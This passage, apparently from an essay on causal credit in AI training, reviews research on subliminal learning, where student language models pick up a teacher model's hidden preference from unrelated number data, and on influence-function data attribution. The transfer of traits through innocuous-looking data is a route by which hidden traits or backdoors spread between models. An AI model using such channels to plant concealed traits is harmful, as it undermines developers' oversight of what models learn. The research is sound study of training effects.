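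It would be natural to conclude that a shared starting model is necessary, and *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that it is. But Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found some transfer without one. They used small Pythia models, some of which share their random initial weights or the order of their pretraining data. The first column of figures shows how many students preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than every control student did. The second shows the median increase in the probability of naming that animal, among those students only:

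| What teacher and student share | Students above every control | Median increase |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Initial weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order, but not initial weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

Sharing a starting model greatly strengthens the effect but isn't necessary for it. The effect's weakness without a shared starting model might explain why Dubiński and colleagues found no effect with Nemotron, since they tried far fewer runs and a harder trait. Tang and colleagues warn that their strongest results across different Pythia models often needed long training, which made the students worse at ordinary language. When they trained students on the teacher's probabilities for each next token instead of on sampled numbers, teacher-student pairs from the same model had no consistent advantage.

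The training procedure can change the outcome even when everything else is the same. Nief and colleagues fine-tuned students with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights whose number depends on a setting called the rank. Students of a wolf-loving teacher named wolves 1.0% of the time at rank 2, 50.4% at rank 32 and 22.0% at rank 256. At rank 32, the figure fell to 12.9% when they were tested without the system prompt used in training. The effect disappeared when Nief and colleagues trained all the weights, but Tang and colleagues found it when training all the weights of a Pythia model. Nief and colleagues therefore go too far in concluding that the whole effect is an artefact of LoRA.

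Even the part of the data that matters varies between models. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones drawn at the same frequencies, so that only the frequencies could transmit the preference. Pythia students still showed 40 to 92% of the original effect, but students from another family, OLMo, showed only 5 to 36%.

They also studied snapshots of the same Pythia model from different points in pretraining. A snapshot could be good at passing on a preference but poor at acquiring one. The effect was roughly the product of a teacher factor and a student factor, with a correction for how close together the snapshots were. This formula explained 90 to 97% of the variation in held-out results.

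Suppose two teachers have factors of 0.2 and 0.8 and two students have factors of 0.1 and 0.5. Switching to the better teacher raises the effect from 0.02 to 0.08 in the first student, and from 0.10 to 0.40 in the second. The gain in points depends on the student, but the better teacher multiplies the effect by four in both. As with steering and examples, the causes can be separated on one scale but not another.

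### Crediting single training examples

Data attribution methods score each training example for its influence on a chosen behaviour. *Concept Influence* (2026) defines this score as how much the behaviour changes when the example is given more or less weight in training. These methods usually aim to estimate a leave-one-out counterfactual, which is how the model's error on a test question would change if the model were retrained without the example.

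Retraining a large model once for every example would be far too expensive. Influence functions therefore estimate the answer from the finished model. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give the score as

I(z, q) = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

Here z is the training example, q is the test question and L is the error. The gradient ∇L shows how the error would change if the weights changed slightly. The Hessian H describes how the average training error curves around the final weights, which determines how far the weights would move without z. A positive score means z helped, because removing it would increase the error on q.

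For example, suppose a model has a single weight w and its error on an example with value x is (w − x)²/2. Training it on 100 examples whose average is 3 sets w to 3. A training example with value 12 has a gradient of 3 − 12 = −9, a test question with value 2 has a gradient of 3 − 2 = 1, and H is 1, so the score is −9. Dividing by the 100 examples predicts that removing this one would change the test error by −0.09. Retraining without it changes w to 2.91 and the error by −0.087, which is close to the estimate.

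Real networks don't satisfy the assumptions behind the formula. Developers usually stop training before the weights settle, and the error doesn't curve upwards in every direction around them. According to *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning*, Bae and colleagues found that practical calculations can instead track roughly how the finished model would respond if it had to stay close to its current state.

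The counterfactual is also not fully definite. *f-INE* (2025) reports that influence scores are inconsistent when only the order of the data changes. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, therefore ask how the dataset affects the distribution of outputs over many training runs. The answer may also depend on what we do to an example. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) compares deleting, upweighting and rewriting the same examples. It also cites findings that influence estimates can correspond only weakly to the real effects of removing or reweighting data in language models.

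Sindlinger and colleagues tested influence functions against retraining. They trained small models with and without every sentence they could find that contained a certain grammatical pattern or supported a certain fact. They looked at test items that only the model with the full data got right. The removed sentences had apparently made the difference for these items, so a good method should rank those sentences highly.

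The share of the ten highest-ranked sentences that had the right pattern depended on what the model had learned. It was up to 86% for items such as "There are few cars", but only 30% for "The boy hurt himself". For facts, the best figure was 35%. Many of the other sentences were still partly relevant, since a sentence like "the boy hurt his knee" could help a model with "the boy hurt himself". The study used small models and one random seed, so the exact percentages may not hold elsewhere.

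Removing sentences that supported the tested facts from the Wikipedia training data reduced accuracy on those facts by only 3.2 points, from 20.5%. The filter probably missed some sentences, but the models may also have guessed facts from indirect evidence. If so, their accuracy may not depend on any small set of sentences.

In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on invented facts, so they knew which documents it had learned each fact from. When they increased the number of documents per fact from 1 to 50, the share of the right documents found by one attribution method, TRAK, fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1, and the share found by another, EK-FAC, fell from 0.70 to 0.45. Searching for matching words worked better than either method.

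But a low score isn't always a mistake. If fifty documents state the same fact, removing one may change nothing, just as the bottle would have shattered without Suzy's throw. Yu and colleagues measured whether a method finds the documents that support a fact, not what would happen without one of them.

They did find a real weakness in the usual calculation. The standard gradient for a token contains the factor 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that token. If the model has learned a fact so well that p = 0.99, the token that states it gets only 1% of the weight it would have without this factor. Removing the factor and counting only the highest-scoring tokens raised the share of correct documents found by 35 to 72 percentage points. On another benchmark, removing the factor alone improved performance in retraining tests by up to 4.9 times. (The same factor may help explain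 inoculation, since an instruction that raises the probability of Spanish makes each Spanish token push the weights less.)

### Does the data deserve special credit?

A defender of parity can cite these experiments. Wrong answers in the training data made the difference between copies of GPT-4o, the starting model made the difference between Qwen and Nemotron, and the LoRA rank made the difference between students of the same teacher model with a preference for wolves. Each of these factors was held fixed in some other comparison. Their effects also depended on one another, so no fixed share of a model's behaviour can be attributed to the data. Weber's restriction to normal changes does little to set the data apart, because developers routinely change the starting model and the training procedure and still get a working model.

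The case for singling out the data is stronger when the question is which trait a model acquires, rather than how strongly it acquires it. In the Pythia experiments, the increase was concentrated on the teacher's animal, while the student's starting model and the procedure mainly affected the size of the increase. The data are therefore more like a dial, and the other factors more like a switch. Suppose a teacher is equally likely to prefer any of 256 animals, and the student adopts the preference only if it has the same starting model as the teacher, which happens half the time. By the calculation used for DNA and polymerase, the data carry 4 bits about the result and the starting model carries 1.

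This is a good reason to look at the data first in an ordinary fine-tuning project. But a starting model can be specific too. If Tan and colleagues had first linked Bob with capitals instead of Spanish, the same second dataset would presumably have left the model speaking Spanish. One could reply that the link came from earlier data, and that every starting model can be traced back to random weights, which contain nothing anyone wanted the model to learn.

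The problem with this reply is that developers don't have to start from random weights and could instead copy the weights of any finished model and do no further training. Measured over every possible starting point, the starting weights are therefore at least as specific for behaviour as the data. Weber could dismiss a similar manipulation of tRNA because no cell could survive it or do it naturally, but developers commonly copy weights. So the data are not special in principle, though they are often the most specific cause among the things a particular team plans to change.

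The comparison with genes also has limits. Each base of DNA determines one base of the RNA, but each training example changes many weights a little, and later examples change the same weights again. A sentence about a knee can affect how the model handles "himself". Although a network can repeat some passages word for word, it doesn't store its training examples piece by piece. The data's specificity therefore belongs mostly to the dataset as a whole, and a single example's contribution is much harder to identify than a single codon's.

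Developers can also set every factor in training, which gives Northcott's objection more force. A starting model stays fixed only because someone decided not to change it, whereas a bacterium's ribosomes are alike without anyone arranging it.
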